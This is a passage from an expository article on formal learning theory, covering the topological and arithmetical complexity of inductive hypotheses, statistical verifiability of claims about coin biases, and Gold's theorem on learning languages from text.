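For the converse, suppose some learner verifies H in the limit. For each n, let Cn be the set of streams on which she returns 1 after n observations and at every later stage. If a stream is outside Cn, she returns something other than 1 at some stage m ≥ n. Her verdict at that stage depends only on the first m observations, so every stream that begins with them is also outside Cn. Hence Cn is closed. Since H is true exactly where her verdicts settle on 1, H is the union of the sets Cn.

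For the learner who judges by the most recent swan, this construction gives the claims "from the nth swan on, all are white". These differ from the claims "at most n swans are black", though the union of each list is F. A hypothesis usually has many such decompositions, and each one yields its own learner.

If we exchange the verdicts 0 and 1, the same proof shows that H is refutable in the limit exactly if its negation is Σ2, that is, if H is Π2. Suppose that H is the union of closed sets C1, C2, … and its negation is the union of closed sets D1, D2, …. A learner can go through the list C1, D1, C2, D2, …, moving to the next set whenever the data rule out the current one, and return 1 at a C and 0 at a D. She eventually stays at the first set that contains the data stream, where her verdict is correct. Conversely, anyone who decides H in the limit also verifies both H and its negation in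 the limit, so both are Σ2. The hypotheses decidable in the limit are therefore exactly the Δ2 ones.

### The demon

To decide F in the limit, a learner would also have to verify "infinitely many swans are black". Schulte and Juhl use a problem with the same structure to show that no learner can do this. In their example, physicists report each year whether they have found a new kind of elementary particle, and the question is whether there are only finitely many kinds. In the proof, an adversary chooses each observation after hearing the learner's last verdict.

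With swans, the demon needs only to show a white one whenever the last verdict was 0 ("infinitely many are black") and a black one otherwise.

- If the learner's verdicts settle on 0, she sees only white swans from then on. F is true, and she is wrong.
- If they settle on 1, she sees only black swans from then on. F is false, and she is wrong.
- If they settle on neither, she has not decided F.

The demon is a way of constructing a data stream on which the learner fails. A learner is a function from data to verdicts, so the demon's rule determines one stream for each learner, and that stream is possible whether or not anyone is trying to mislead her. The rule can also start after any finite data sequence, so however many swans she has examined, she fails on some continuation. Waiting for more data before giving a verdict therefore does not help.

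The argument does not show that a learner will probably fail. A learner who always returns 0 is wrong only on streams with finitely many Bs, and only countably many of the uncountably many streams have finitely many Bs. This method would therefore meet a standard that requires success only on almost all streams, even though the learner ignores the data.

The demon argument also shows that no single method decides F on every stream, which is the missing step in the case against a universal scientific method.

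Schulte and Juhl report a result by Juhl that, if one assumes the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, some hypothesis has neither a reliable learner nor a demon who defeats every learner. If one instead assumes the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice, every hypothesis has one or the other. For Borel hypotheses, one of the two always exists without any special assumption, because the learner and the demon are playing an infinite game, and Donald Martin proved in 1975 that one player has a winning strategy in every game of this kind with a Borel winning condition.

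### The same hypothesis under other assumptions

Suppose the ornithologist knows that all but finitely many swans share a colour, but not which colour. Call this assumption K. Under K, if F is false, then only finitely many swans are white, so the negation of F is the union of the refutable claims "at most n swans are white". Both F and its negation are Σ2 relative to K, so F is decidable in the limit. The learner who judges by the colour of the last swan decides it, because the colour eventually stops varying on every stream K allows. The demon's rule, used against her, produces an endless alternation of black and white, which K excludes.

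The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a steadier rule for this problem. The ornithologist starts with either colour and switches only when more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other one. If she starts with white and sees ten black swans scattered singly among white ones, she never changes her mind, whereas the learner who goes by the last swan changes hers twenty times. But the steadier rule can be slow. If 100 white swans are followed only by black ones, it switches at the 234th black swan. Neither rule has a bound on its changes of mind, and under K no reliable rule has even an ordinal bound.

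Other assumptions give F other grades:

| What the ornithologist assumes | What happens to F | Grade of F |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She can verify it in the limit but not decide it | Σ2 |
| All but finitely many swans share a colour | She can decide it in the limit | Δ2 |
| The black swans number at most five, or infinitely many | The sixth black swan refutes it | Π1 |
| If infinitely many swans are black, two white ones never come in a row | Two white swans in a row prove it | Σ1 |
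| One of the two colours occurs at most ten times | The first 21 swans settle it | Δ1, with a deadline |

The last row holds because one colour must occur at least eleven times among 21 swans. F is the same sentence about swans in every row, so a grade belongs to a hypothesis together with a set of assumptions. The Stanford entry notes that in many fields the pivotal assumptions are those that make reliable inquiry feasible, and compares them with the assumptions built into what Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm.

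The fact that an assumption makes a question solvable is not evidence that the assumption is true. The ornithologist also cannot begin by deciding whether K is true. If all streams are possible, K is a Σ2 hypothesis that no learner can decide in the limit, just as no learner can decide her original question.

### Choosing among many hypotheses

An inquirer often wants to find the one true hypothesis in a list of rivals. For a finite or countable list, some learner can identify the true hypothesis in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is a countable union of refutable claims.

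The proof again merges the lists of refutable claims for all the hypotheses into a single sequence, which is possible because there are countably many lists and each is countable. The learner always conjectures the hypothesis to which the first unrefuted claim belongs. Conversely, a learner who identifies the true hypothesis can verify each hypothesis on the list by returning 1 whenever she conjectures it and 0 otherwise. Schulte and Juhl instead require each hypothesis to be decidable in the limit. The two conditions are equivalent because the negation of one hypothesis is the disjunction of all the others.

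The learner's method resembles Popper's conjectures and refutations, except that she tests claims stronger than the hypotheses themselves. The Stanford entry compares this with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which a general research tradition adds auxiliary hypotheses until it yields something testable. An ornithologist who believes F can work with "at most 10 swans are black" and, if that is refuted, replace it with "at most 100" without abandoning F.

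Suppose an ornithologist wants to know how many swans are black. If the possible answers are 0, 1, 2, … and "infinitely many", no learner can always find the right one in the limit, because "infinitely many" is not a countable union of refutable claims. If she knows that the number is finite, she can find it by conjecturing the number she has counted so far.

Genin calls hypotheses of the right form research programmes. He says the condition that H and its negation must both have this form explains why science typically focuses on competitions between two salient research programmes and leaves out the catch-all "neither". The swan example fits this description. Without K, there could also be infinitely many black swans and infinitely many white ones, and adding this third possibility makes the question unsolvable. But a catch-all makes a question unsolvable only when its grade is too high.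 If "neither" is also a countable union of refutable claims, a learner can put it on her list with the others.

### Locally closed sets

The claims "at most 2 swans are black" and "at most 3 swans are black" overlap. For some purposes it is better to divide F into mutually exclusive claims, such as "exactly n swans are black" for each n. Not all of these are refutable. For example, "exactly 2 swans are black" is false on WWWW…, but no finite part of that stream refutes it. It is the conjunction of a verifiable claim, "at least 2 are black", and a refutable one, "at most 2 are black". Topologists call such an intersection of an open set and a closed set locally closed.

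When a locally closed hypothesis is true, the data eventually prove its verifiable part, and from then on the hypothesis is refutable. Genin calls such hypotheses "verifutable" and thinks that concrete scientific hypotheses are typically of this kind. An example is the law that Y = αX² + βX with α different from 0, tested by inexact measurements. The law is not verifiable, because a cubic curve with a tiny cubic term would fit the same measurements. It is not refutable either, because if the truth is a straight line, some very flat parabola always fits. But if the law is true, the measurements eventually exclude every straight line, and after that they would eventually refute the law if it were false.

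*On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) proves that a question is solvable in the limit if and only if it has at most countably many answers and each is a countable union of locally closed sets. The locally closed sets can always be chosen to be disjoint. Removing from each set everything that belongs to an earlier one leaves a finite Boolean combination of open sets. This splits into finitely many disjoint differences between nested open sets, each of which is locally closed.

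For data streams, this theorem is equivalent to the one about refutable claims, because an open set is a countable union of fans and every fan is closed. Genin and Kelly's general condition for the equivalence is that the topology is metrizable, meaning that it comes from some measure of distance. Some natural kinds of data do not meet this condition. For example, an unknown whole number i may have to be found from upper bounds such as "i is at most 9" and "i is at most 5", where every true bound eventually turns up. Luo and Schulte's problem of finding where a set of whole numbers begins has this structure, so a learner can solve it.

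Yet "i is 5" is not a union of refutable claims. Any refutable claim that is true when i is 5 must also be true when i is 6. If i were 6, the data could never refute the claim, because every bound that holds for 6 also holds for 5. But "i is 5" is locally closed, because it is the conjunction of the verifiable "i is at most 5" and the refutable "i is at least 5".

In problems like this one, the observations may arrive in any order, so a single state of the world can produce many data streams, and the proof of the theorem has to allow for that. Suppose a learner verifies a hypothesis A in the limit. A finite data sequence is a locking sequence for a state in A if its data are true in that state and no further true data would make her give up A. Every state in A has a locking sequence. If some state had none, we could take a complete stream of data for it and, before each observation, insert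 true data that make her give up A. The result would be another complete stream for the same state, on which she would never settle on A.

For each finite data sequence σ, let A(σ) be the set of states in A for which σ is a locking sequence. There are only countably many finite sequences, so A is a countable union of these sets. Each A(σ) is the conjunction of the verifiable claim that the data in σ are true and the refutable claim that the data will never refute A(σ). To see why, take a state in which both claims hold. Any true data extending σ are also true in some state in A(σ), so the learner sticks to A. She therefore settles on A in this state. Since she verifies A in the limit, A is true there, and σ is a locking sequence for this state.

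In the other direction, the learner looks for the first locally closed piece of A such that the data have verified its verifiable half and have not refuted its refutable half. She returns 1 if this is the same piece as at the previous stage, and 0 if it is a new piece or there is none. This rule slightly corrects the one printed in Baltag and colleagues' proof, which tests only the first piece whose verifiable half the data have verified and never moves on. If F is divided into "exactly 0 black swans", "exactly 1" and so on, a learner following the printed rule answers "no" forever after one black swan. The theorem still holds.

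### When a learner can find the true state of the world

The most detailed question an inquirer can ask is which possible state is the actual one, so that each answer is a single state. Baltag and colleagues show that a learner can identify the actual state in the limit if and only if the space has at most countably many states and satisfies the topological condition TD.

The TD condition requires that every state s have some finite body of data, true in s, after which s becomes refutable. Once the learner has seen those data, further observations will eventually refute s if it is not the actual state.

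The problem of upper bounds satisfies TD. After the bound "at most 5", the only rivals to 5 are smaller numbers, and if one of them is the true number, a smaller upper bound will eventually appear and refute 5. TD fails if the learner instead sees lower bounds ("at least 3", "at least 7") and the number may be infinite. Every lower bound that is true of a finite number is also true of infinity, so if the number is finite, the data never refute "infinite". A demon can then keep the learner from converging to the truth. He raises the bounds until she conjectures "infinite", stops raising them until she conjectures a finite number, and then starts again. If infinity is excluded, TD holds, and the learner succeeds by conjecturing the highest bound so far.

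A learner can respond to only countably many finite data sequences, so she can name only countably many states. A physical quantity that may take any real value therefore cannot be identified exactly, even by someone who measures it ever more precisely. Coarser questions about it may still be manageable. For example, "the quantity is rational" is verifiable in the limit, because there are countably many rational numbers and sufficiently precise measurement refutes any wrong one. The countability requirement applies to learners who have to name the state. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible* considers learners who instead have to predict and may make only finitely many errors, and proves that they can succeed exactly if the class of hypotheses is a countable union of online learnable classes, meaning classes for which some learner can bound her errors in advance. Such a union may be uncountable.

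Disjoint pieces also help to prove a result about the theory of rational belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. In this theory, an agent can be modelled as ranking all possible states by plausibility in advance, then believing whatever holds in the most plausible states that fit the data. Baltag and colleagues prove that for every solvable question, some ranking leads such an agent to the right answer.

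A learner may have to distinguish more states than the question does. Suppose a guidebook claims that lake 1 has only white swans and that lake 2 has a black one. An ornithologist at one of the lakes knows which lake it is and wants to know whether the guidebook is right about it. If she ranks "right" above "wrong", then at lake 2 she will go on believing the guidebook even if no black swan ever appears. If she ranks "wrong" above "right", then at lake 1 she will go on distrusting it even if all the swans there are white. She can avoid both errors by ranking "no black swan" above "a black swan" at each lake, which is a finer distinction than the question asks for. Genin gave the abstract version of this example.

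A second drawback appears in the problem of upper bounds, where the agent must rank larger numbers as more plausible, so no state is the most plausible. Before she has any data, she believes of every n that the unknown number is greater than n, and these beliefs cannot all be true. Baltag and colleagues prove that some problems cannot be solved without rankings of this kind, and leave open whether solving them is worth holding inconsistent beliefs.

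### Showing that a grade cannot be lowered

The demon argument proves that F is not Π2 when all streams are possible. The other way to establish a lower bound on a problem's grade is to prove completeness, which requires translating every problem in the class into the one at hand. Logicians call such a translation a continuous reduction.

We can now show that F is complete for Σ2. Let A be any Σ2 hypothesis. By Kelly's theorem, some learner verifies A in the limit. As the learner reads x, we write W each time it returns 1 and B each time it returns anything else. The resulting stream has finitely many Bs exactly if the learner's outputs settle on 1, which happens exactly if A is true on x. So any learner that verifies a hypothesis in the limit gives a reduction of that hypothesis to F.

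Once one hypothesis is known to be complete, reducing it to another in the same class shows that the other is complete too. The assumption K, that all but finitely many swans share a colour, is Σ2 because it is the disjunction of two Σ2 hypotheses. F reduces to K by the map that copies a stream x but writes BW in place of each B. If x has finitely many Bs, the new stream is eventually all Ws, and K is true on it. If x has infinitely many Bs, the new stream has infinitely many of both letters, and K is false. K is therefore complete for Σ2, so the ornithologist cannot decide it in the limit.

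The method also works at higher levels. Suppose the swans come from infinitely many islands, and consider the Σ3 hypothesis that some island supplies infinitely many black ones. Any Σ3 hypothesis A is a union of Π2 hypotheses P1, P2, …, and for each i some learner Li verifies in the limit that Pi is false. The reduction goes through all pairs of numbers i and n in a single sequence and reports one swan from island i for each pair. The swan is white if Li returns 1 after the first n observations of x, and black otherwise. Island i then supplies infinitely many black swans exactly if Li never settles on 1, that is, if Pi is true on x. So A reduces to the island hypothesis, which is therefore complete for Σ3, and no learner can verify or refute it even in the limit.

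A reduction counts only if the streams it produces are possible under the background assumptions. The translation that proves F complete can produce streams with infinitely many swans of each colour. These are impossible under K, so the proof does not apply to K, where F is in fact easier.

If all streams are possible and the learner has unlimited computing power, a demon argument proves completeness, because work by William Wadge and Martin implies that any Borel set of streams that is Σn but not Πn is complete for Σn. The corresponding claim about the arithmetical hierarchy is false even at level one. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed Σ1 sets of numbers that are neither Π1 nor complete. For computable learners, a proof of completeness therefore requires an explicit translation that a program can carry out.

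## Coins and long-run frequencies

No learner can verify or refute the island hypothesis about swans, even in the limit, and an ordinary claim about a coin is just as hard. A statistician tosses a coin forever, recording H for heads and T for tails, and asks whether the limiting frequency of heads is one half. This claim, L, means that the share of heads among the tosses so far tends to one half. L has a very different grade from the claim that the coin's chance of heads is one half, though people often treat the two as equivalent.

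### A limiting frequency as a set of streams

Let f(n) be the share of heads among the first n tosses. L is true on a stream if for every k there is an m such that for all n ≥ m, f(n) is within 1/k of one half. A program can check the last condition from the first n tosses. Three alternating quantifiers precede it, starting with "for all", so L is Π3 in both the Borel and the arithmetical hierarchy.

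No finite amount of data logically constrains L. After a million heads in a row, f(n) can still tend to one half or to any other number from 0 to 1, because the first million tosses make up a smaller and smaller fraction of the stream as it grows.

Ki and Linton (1994), in *Normal numbers and subsets of N with given densities*, proved that L is complete for Π3, as is the corresponding set for every other limiting frequency. For L, the island swans give a short proof. With the islands numbered from 1, a stream of swans translates into a stream of tosses that has equal numbers of heads and tails after each swan. A white swan becomes HT. A black swan from island i becomes heads until their share of all tosses so far exceeds one half by at least 1/(4i), then tails until the numbers are equal again.

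If some island i supplies infinitely many black swans, the share of heads rises above one half by 1/(4i) infinitely often, so L is false. If every island supplies only finitely many, the black swans eventually all come from islands with high numbers, so the upward swings shrink towards zero and L is true. The claim that every island supplies only finitely many black swans is Π3-complete, so L is too, and no learner can verify or refute L in the limit. Airey, Jackson and colleagues (2018) point out that a Π3-complete set cannot even be a countable union of Π2 sets.

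A much stronger claim about the stream can have the same grade. A stream is normal to base two if every block of tosses has the long-run frequency expected of a fair coin, such as one eighth for HTH. Ki and Linton showed that normality to any fixed base is Π3-complete. In *Normal Numbers and the Borel Hierarchy*, Becher, Heiber and Slaman (2013) proved the same for numbers normal to every base, in both the Borel hierarchy and its computable counterpart.

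### Confidence that tends to one

L does meet Kelly's gradual standard, which requires the learner's degree of confidence to tend to 1 on exactly the streams where the hypothesis is true. The statistician can return 1 − 2|f(n) − ½|, which tends to 1 exactly if f(n) tends to one half. This number is 0 if every toss has come up heads and 0.8 after 60 heads in 100 tosses.

Every Π3 hypothesis has such a learner. Let H be the intersection of the Σ2 hypotheses S1, S2, S3, …, and for each i let some learner Li verify Si in the limit. At every stage, find the smallest i for which Li does not currently return 1, and report confidence 1 − 1/i. (If there is no such i among the first n learners at stage n, report 1 − 1/(n+1).)

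- Suppose H is true. For any k, the learners L1, …, Lk all settle on 1, after which the confidence stays above 1 − 1/k. So it tends to 1.
- Suppose H is false. Then some Li never settles on 1. Each time it returns something else, the confidence is at most 1 − 1/i. This happens infinitely often, so the confidence does not tend to 1.

Conversely, every hypothesis that some learner verifies gradually is Π3, because "the confidence tends to 1" has the form "for all, there exists, for all", followed by a condition on finitely many observations.

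This confidence is not the probability that L is true. After exactly 500,000 heads in a million tosses it equals 1, although those tosses leave L as undecided as before. On a stream where f(n) swings forever between 0.4 and 0.5, the confidence keeps returning to about 1 and falling back to 0.8. The statistician can never tell from the confidence whether she is on such a stream.

Background assumptions lower the grade of L. Suppose she knows that f(n) tends to some limit. Then L is true exactly if, for every k, f(n) comes within 1/k of one half infinitely often, which is a Π2 condition. She can now refute L in the limit but still cannot verify it. If she also knows that the limit is either one half or two thirds, she can decide L in the limit by choosing whichever value is nearer to f(n), though no finite number of tosses makes her certain.

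Without such assumptions, deciding L takes three nested limits. For fixed k and m, one checks whether f stays within 1/k of one half from the mth toss to the nth, then lets n grow, then m, then k. Some mathematicians grade computational problems by the number of nested limits needed to solve them, called the Solvability Complexity Index. Sorg (2026), in *Foundational Analysis of the Solvability Complexity Index*, shows that the unrestricted index does not measure computability, because its definition allows any processing of the finite data, computable or not.

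### Chances and the weak topology

The statistician now asks about the coin itself, assuming that the tosses are independent and that each has the same chance p of heads, called the bias. A hypothesis is now a set of biases instead of a set of streams. If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, every finite sequence of tosses has some chance of occurring, so no data contradict a hypothesis about such biases. If the definitions of "verifiable" and "refutable" were taken literally, almost no hypothesis about p would be either.

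Genin and Kelly therefore relax the requirements for verification. A hypothesis H is statistically verifiable if, for every error bound α > 0, there is a method that conjectures H with probability at most α at each sample size when H is false, and with probability tending to 1 as the sample grows when H is true. The statistician has a different method for each bound, unlike an ornithologist, who can verify "some raven is not black" with a single method that never errs.

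The matching notion of nearness is the weak topology on probability measures. A sequence of measures converges weakly to a measure μ if the probability of every event A converges to μ(A), except perhaps for events whose boundary has positive probability under μ. The exception concerns continuous measurements, where classifying a value exactly on the edge of a region would take infinite precision. For coins, weak convergence is convergence of the bias, so coins with biases 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001, … converge to the fair coin.

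Genin and Kelly prove that, under mild conditions on the sample space, the statistically verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of the weak topology. The weak topology is therefore the only one with this property.

To prove that a verifiable hypothesis H about a coin's bias must be open, suppose H is not open. Then H contains a bias p with biases outside H arbitrarily close to it. A method that verifies H must, at some sample size, conjecture H with chance greater than α when the bias is p. At that sample size, the chance is a polynomial in the bias, so it varies continuously. The method therefore also conjectures H with chance greater than α at some nearby bias outside H, which violates the error bound.

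In the other direction, every open set of biases is a countable union of open intervals, so it is enough to verify claims of the form "p is greater than b" and their mirror images, and to divide the allowance α among them. The test conjectures "p is greater than b" whenever f(n) ≥ b + t(n), where

t(n) = √( ln(π²n²/6α) / 2n ).

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average strays far from its expected value. Here it implies that the test errs after n tosses with chance at most 6α/(π²n²). These bounds add up to α over all n, so the chance that the test ever errs is at most α. If p is greater than b, then with probability one f(n) tends to p while t(n) shrinks to 0, so the test eventually conjectures "p is greater than b" and never changes its conjecture again.

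The hypothesis "p is exactly one half" is a single point, which is closed but not open, so it is statistically refutable but not verifiable. L, by contrast, is Π3. To refute the hypothesis with a total error of at most 5%, a statistician can allow 2.5% for each side and reject fairness if f(n) differs from one half by at least about 0.26 after 100 tosses, 0.034 after 10,000 or 0.004 after a million.

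She cannot confirm fairness as safely. A coin with bias 0.500001 is not fair, but after a million tosses, any method's chance of reaching a given verdict differs by at most about 0.001 between this coin and a fair one. So a method that is likely to call the fair coin fair is almost as likely to call this one fair. In *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference*, Kelly and Genin compare the textbook advice never to accept a null hypothesis to a sceptic's refusal to infer, from a run of 0s, that a device will produce only 0s for ever. They propose calling an inference "deductive" if its procedure guarantees a low chance of error, on the grounds that a desktop calculator also has a small chance of returning a wrong sum.

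### What the lower grade costs

The drop from Π3 to Π1 happens without ruling out any streams. A fair coin can in principle land heads for ever, and on that stream the statistician rejects fairness and never reverses the verdict. Her guarantee concerns the chance of a correct verdict at each sample size, so single streams of probability zero do not affect it (whether an inquirer may ignore such streams is discussed in the case of universal Bayesian prediction). On such a stream L can be false even though p is one half, because the strong law of large numbers implies only that a fair coin makes L true with probability one.

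The other drawback is the assumption of independence. Suppose the first toss is fair and every later toss copies it. Each toss then has a one-half chance of heads, but the stream is either HHHH… or TTTT…, and the test above is certain to reject the true claim that the chance is one half. The probability of a sequence is the product of the chances of its single tosses when the tosses are independent, but in general those chances do not determine it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientific theories typically predict later data from earlier data, so a framework that requires independent observations is harder to apply to them.

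### Is the bias a rational number?

The rational numbers between 0 and 1 can be listed, for example in order of their denominators, so "the bias is rational" is a countable union of single points. Each point is closed, so the hypothesis is Σ2 in the weak topology. Genin and Kelly proved that the Σ2 hypotheses are again exactly those a learner can verify in the limit, now with probability one.

Her method is the one that worked for swans, except that a statistical test replaces outright refutation. After each toss, she finds the first rational on the list that lies within t(n) of f(n). If it is the same one as before, she returns "rational", and otherwise "not yet". If the bias is rational, then with probability one the test eventually rejects everything ahead of it on the list and she settles on it. If the bias is 1/√2, she passes through fractions such as 2/3, 5/7, 12/17 and 29/41 and never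 settles on one.

"The bias is irrational" is not Σ2. If it were, the irrationals between 0 and 1 would be a union of countably many closed sets, none of which contains an interval, since every interval contains a rational. Adding each rational as a single point would then cover the whole segment with countably many such sets, which Baire's theorem rules out. So the question is not Δ2, and no learner can decide it in the limit. The corresponding claim about frequencies is harder still, since Ki and Linton showed that "the limiting frequency is rational" is complete for the class of differences between two Π3 sets.

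*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) compares five questions about a coin. For each question, the statistician assumes that one of the two answers is true, and the grades are relative to that assumption.

| Question about the bias | Grade of the two answers | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rational or irrational? | "Irrational" is not Σ2 | No test converges to the truth on both sides |
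| Rational, or a rational plus √2? | Both Σ2, neither closed | The chance of a correct verdict tends to 1, with no bound on error |
| At most ½, or more? | "At most ½" is closed | As above, and she can bound the chance of error if the bias is at most ½ |
| Below ½ or above it, with ½ excluded? | Both open and closed | She can bound the chance of a wrong verdict on both sides, but may have to suspend judgement for a long time |
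| Below ½ − ε or above ½ + ε? | A gap separates them | One sample size works for every bias |

The last row is the statistical form of decision by a deadline. With ε = 0.05, for example, a majority verdict after 600 tosses has less than a 5% chance of being wrong. In the second row, the learner keeps one list for each answer, finds the first entry in each list that fits the data, and chooses the answer whose entry comes earlier.

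In 1973 the information theorist Thomas Cover found a way around the result in the first row. According to Boeken and colleagues, he showed that a consistent test can separate rational from irrational biases if we exclude a set of irrational biases with measure zero, meaning a total length of zero.

One can build such a test by giving verdicts only at checkpoints, after 10, 100, 1,000, … tosses. At checkpoint j, after n = 10^j tosses, the statistician says "rational" if f(n) is within t(n) of one of the first j rationals on her list, and "irrational" otherwise. If the bias is rational, it eventually appears among those j, and with probability one she settles on the right answer. If it is irrational, she can keep making mistakes forever only if the bias lies within 2t(n) of one of those j rationals at infinitely many checkpoints. At checkpoint j, the intervals of radius 2t(n) around those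 rationals have a total length of at most 4j·t(n). The sum of these lengths over all checkpoints is finite, so the biases that fall into infinitely many of the intervals have measure zero. They are the irrational numbers that fractions approximate extraordinarily well, and 1/√2 is not among them.

A set can be negligible because it has measure zero, or in the topological sense that it is meagre, meaning that it lies in a countable union of closed sets that contain no intervals. By the Baire argument, any test that converges to the truth for every rational bias succeeds only on a meagre set of irrational biases. Cover's test succeeds on almost all irrational biases as measured by length, but fails on almost all of them in the topological sense. Belot's objection to Bayesian convergence rests on the same conflict between measure and topology.

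### Which pairs of hypotheses a test can tell apart

Amir Dembo and Yuval Peres showed in 1994 that whenever two incompatible hypotheses are both Σ2 in the weak topology, relative to the assumption that one of them is true, some test settles on the right one with probability one. The converse fails without further conditions. In their counterexample, a device produces the same real number x at every observation, and the question is whether x is rational. A test that could inspect x exactly would answer after one observation, even though "x is irrational" is not Σ2.

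No instrument could carry out that test, because any measurement of finite precision is compatible with both rational and irrational values. Dembo and Peres excluded such cases by assuming that the probability measures have sufficiently regular densities. Genin and Kelly instead allowed only tests for which a borderline sample has probability zero. Boeken and colleagues assume nothing about the measures. They require that whenever a test accepts or rejects, some finite precision is enough to establish the verdict, and they let the test suspend judgement otherwise. Under this requirement, two hypotheses have a consistent test if and only if both are Σ2.

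They apply the result to conditional independence, the claim that X and Y are independent once Z is known. Many causal discovery programs, which infer a graph of causes from data, rely on tests of such claims. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters showed in 2020 that, without further assumptions, a test that limits false rejections to 5% has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given dependence. This left open whether a test without such a limit could converge to the truth. László Györfi and Harro Walk proposed one in 2012, but Matey Neykov and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof.

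For finite-precision data, no such test of conditional independence exists if Z varies continuously. Any joint distribution can be approximated by finitely many point masses, and these can be shifted slightly so that no two share a value of Z. Z then determines both X and Y, so they are independent given Z. Conditional independence therefore holds arbitrarily close to every distribution, and Boeken and colleagues prove the same of conditional dependence. By Baire's theorem, two complementary hypotheses with this property cannot both be Σ2.

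Conditional independence becomes testable again if we assume smoothness, meaning that the distribution of X given Z = z changes with z at no more than a set rate. Under this assumption, the conditionally independent distributions form a closed set, so data can refute conditional independence. The smooth distributions also form a closed set, so data can refute smoothness too. Boeken and colleagues therefore call their test "in a precise sense, assumption-free". That description is fair for the combined claim "smooth and conditionally independent", but a rejection does not show which part is false, and no data can verify smoothness.

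Causal discovery programs usually also assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves, for a restricted class of causal models, that the faithful ones form an open and dense set, so programs that rely on faithfulness converge to the truth on a topologically large domain. This does not make unfaithful models improbable, since an open and dense set can have very small measure. For example, small intervals around all the rationals form such a set, and their total length can be as small as one likes. *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests* (2026) also starts from the Σ2 criterion and develops tests with three verdicts for causal questions that the data settle only in part.

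### When more data lowers the chance of being right

A method can converge in chance to the truth even if its chance of conjecturing the true hypothesis sometimes falls as the sample grows. Such a fall is called a chance reversal, and it is the statistical counterpart of a regressive change of mind. In the Stanford entry's example, a trial of an effective vaccine has a 90% chance of showing that the vaccine works with 1,000 patients, but only an 80% chance with 1,500 patients and the same method of analysis.

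Standard methods behave like this even with a few tosses. Suppose the statistician tests whether a coin's bias is at most one half and limits false rejections to 5%. If the true bias is 0.9, her chance of rejecting correctly goes down before it goes up:

| Tosses | Heads needed to reject | Chance of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 6 | 53% |
| 7 | 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 7 | 81% |

With five to seven tosses, allowing even one tail would raise the chance of a wrong rejection above the 5% limit. She can therefore reject only if every toss lands heads, which becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows. With eight tosses, she can reject even if one lands tails.

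Reversals are difficult to avoid altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Genin showed that in many situations a method can at least keep every drop below a chosen threshold, and proved an Ockham theorem about what such methods may conjecture.

When the question is whether a coin is fair, a bound on reversals favours the simpler answer, "fair". Suppose a method's chance of a correct verdict tends to 1 for every bias and never drops by more than 5 percentage points between any two sample sizes. (Bounding only the drops from one size to the next would be weaker, because small drops can add up, as they do in the table.) Suppose also that at some sample size the method has a 20% chance of calling a fair coin unfair. Because the method converges to the truth, this chance must be below 1% at some later size. Both chances vary continuously with the bias, so they are almost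 the same for a coin that is very slightly unfair. For that coin "unfair" is the correct verdict, so the chance of a correct verdict drops by about 19 points, which the bound forbids. The same reasoning rules out any chance above 5% of calling a fair coin unfair. A 5-point limit on reversals therefore implies the usual 5% limit on rejecting a true null hypothesis, which textbooks present as a convention.

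## Learning a language from examples

The statistician can disregard unlucky runs of tosses because they have probability zero. A linguist listening to an unknown language cannot disregard unlucky cases this way, because she has no probabilities for the order in which she will hear its sentences.

In Gold's 1967 model, a language is a set of finite strings of symbols, and a grammar for a language is a program that lists exactly its strings. The linguist knows a family of languages that includes the unknown one. She identifies the family in the limit if, for every language in it and every order of the data, her conjectures eventually settle on one correct grammar for that language.

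Gold considered two kinds of data. A text is an endless list that contains every string of the language at least once and no other strings. An informant eventually presents every possible string, each labeled "in" or "out" of the language. Beros, Gao and Zilles (2016), in *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models*, think that children learn mainly from positive examples. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who pointed to evidence that adults seldom correct children's grammar and that children take little notice of the corrections.

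With an informant, the linguist can identify any family that she can put in a list. She conjectures the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far, which works because every wrong language is refuted by the label of some string. A program can follow this method if one program can decide, for every language on the list and every string, whether the string belongs. (Gold's result about the family of all computable functions, which no program can list in this way, comes up with universal Bayesian prediction.)

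A learner given a text is never told that a string is outside the language. If the true language is a proper subset of the one she has conjectured, no string she hears will ever refute her conjecture.

### Gold's theorem

Suppose the family consists of all the finite languages. The linguist can identify it by conjecturing exactly the strings she has heard so far, because a text for a finite language has no new strings after finitely many steps.

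If we add one infinite language, L∞, whose strings are a, aa, aaa and so on, then no learner, computable or not, can identify the enlarged family from text. The proof again uses a demon who chooses the data.

1. He repeats a until she conjectures {a}. She must do so eventually, because a, a, a, … is a text for {a}.
2. He says aa, and then repeats a and aa until she conjectures {a, aa}.
3. He says aaa, and continues in the same way.

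The stream contains every string of L∞, so it is a text for L∞. But the learner changes her conjecture infinitely often on it, so she does not identify L∞. The same argument works for any other infinite language, since the demon can introduce its strings one by one.

The theorem is the swan problem in another form. To translate a stream of swans into strings, we start with the string a, repeat the last string for each white swan, and write the next longer string for each black swan. The result is a text for a finite language if there are finitely many black swans, and a text for L∞ otherwise. A learner that could identify the family could therefore decide in the limit whether only finitely many swans are black. The translation also shows that "the language is finite" is Σ2-complete relative to this family.

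Many families of languages that computer scientists use, such as the regular and context-free languages, contain all finite languages and some infinite ones, so no learner can identify these families from text.

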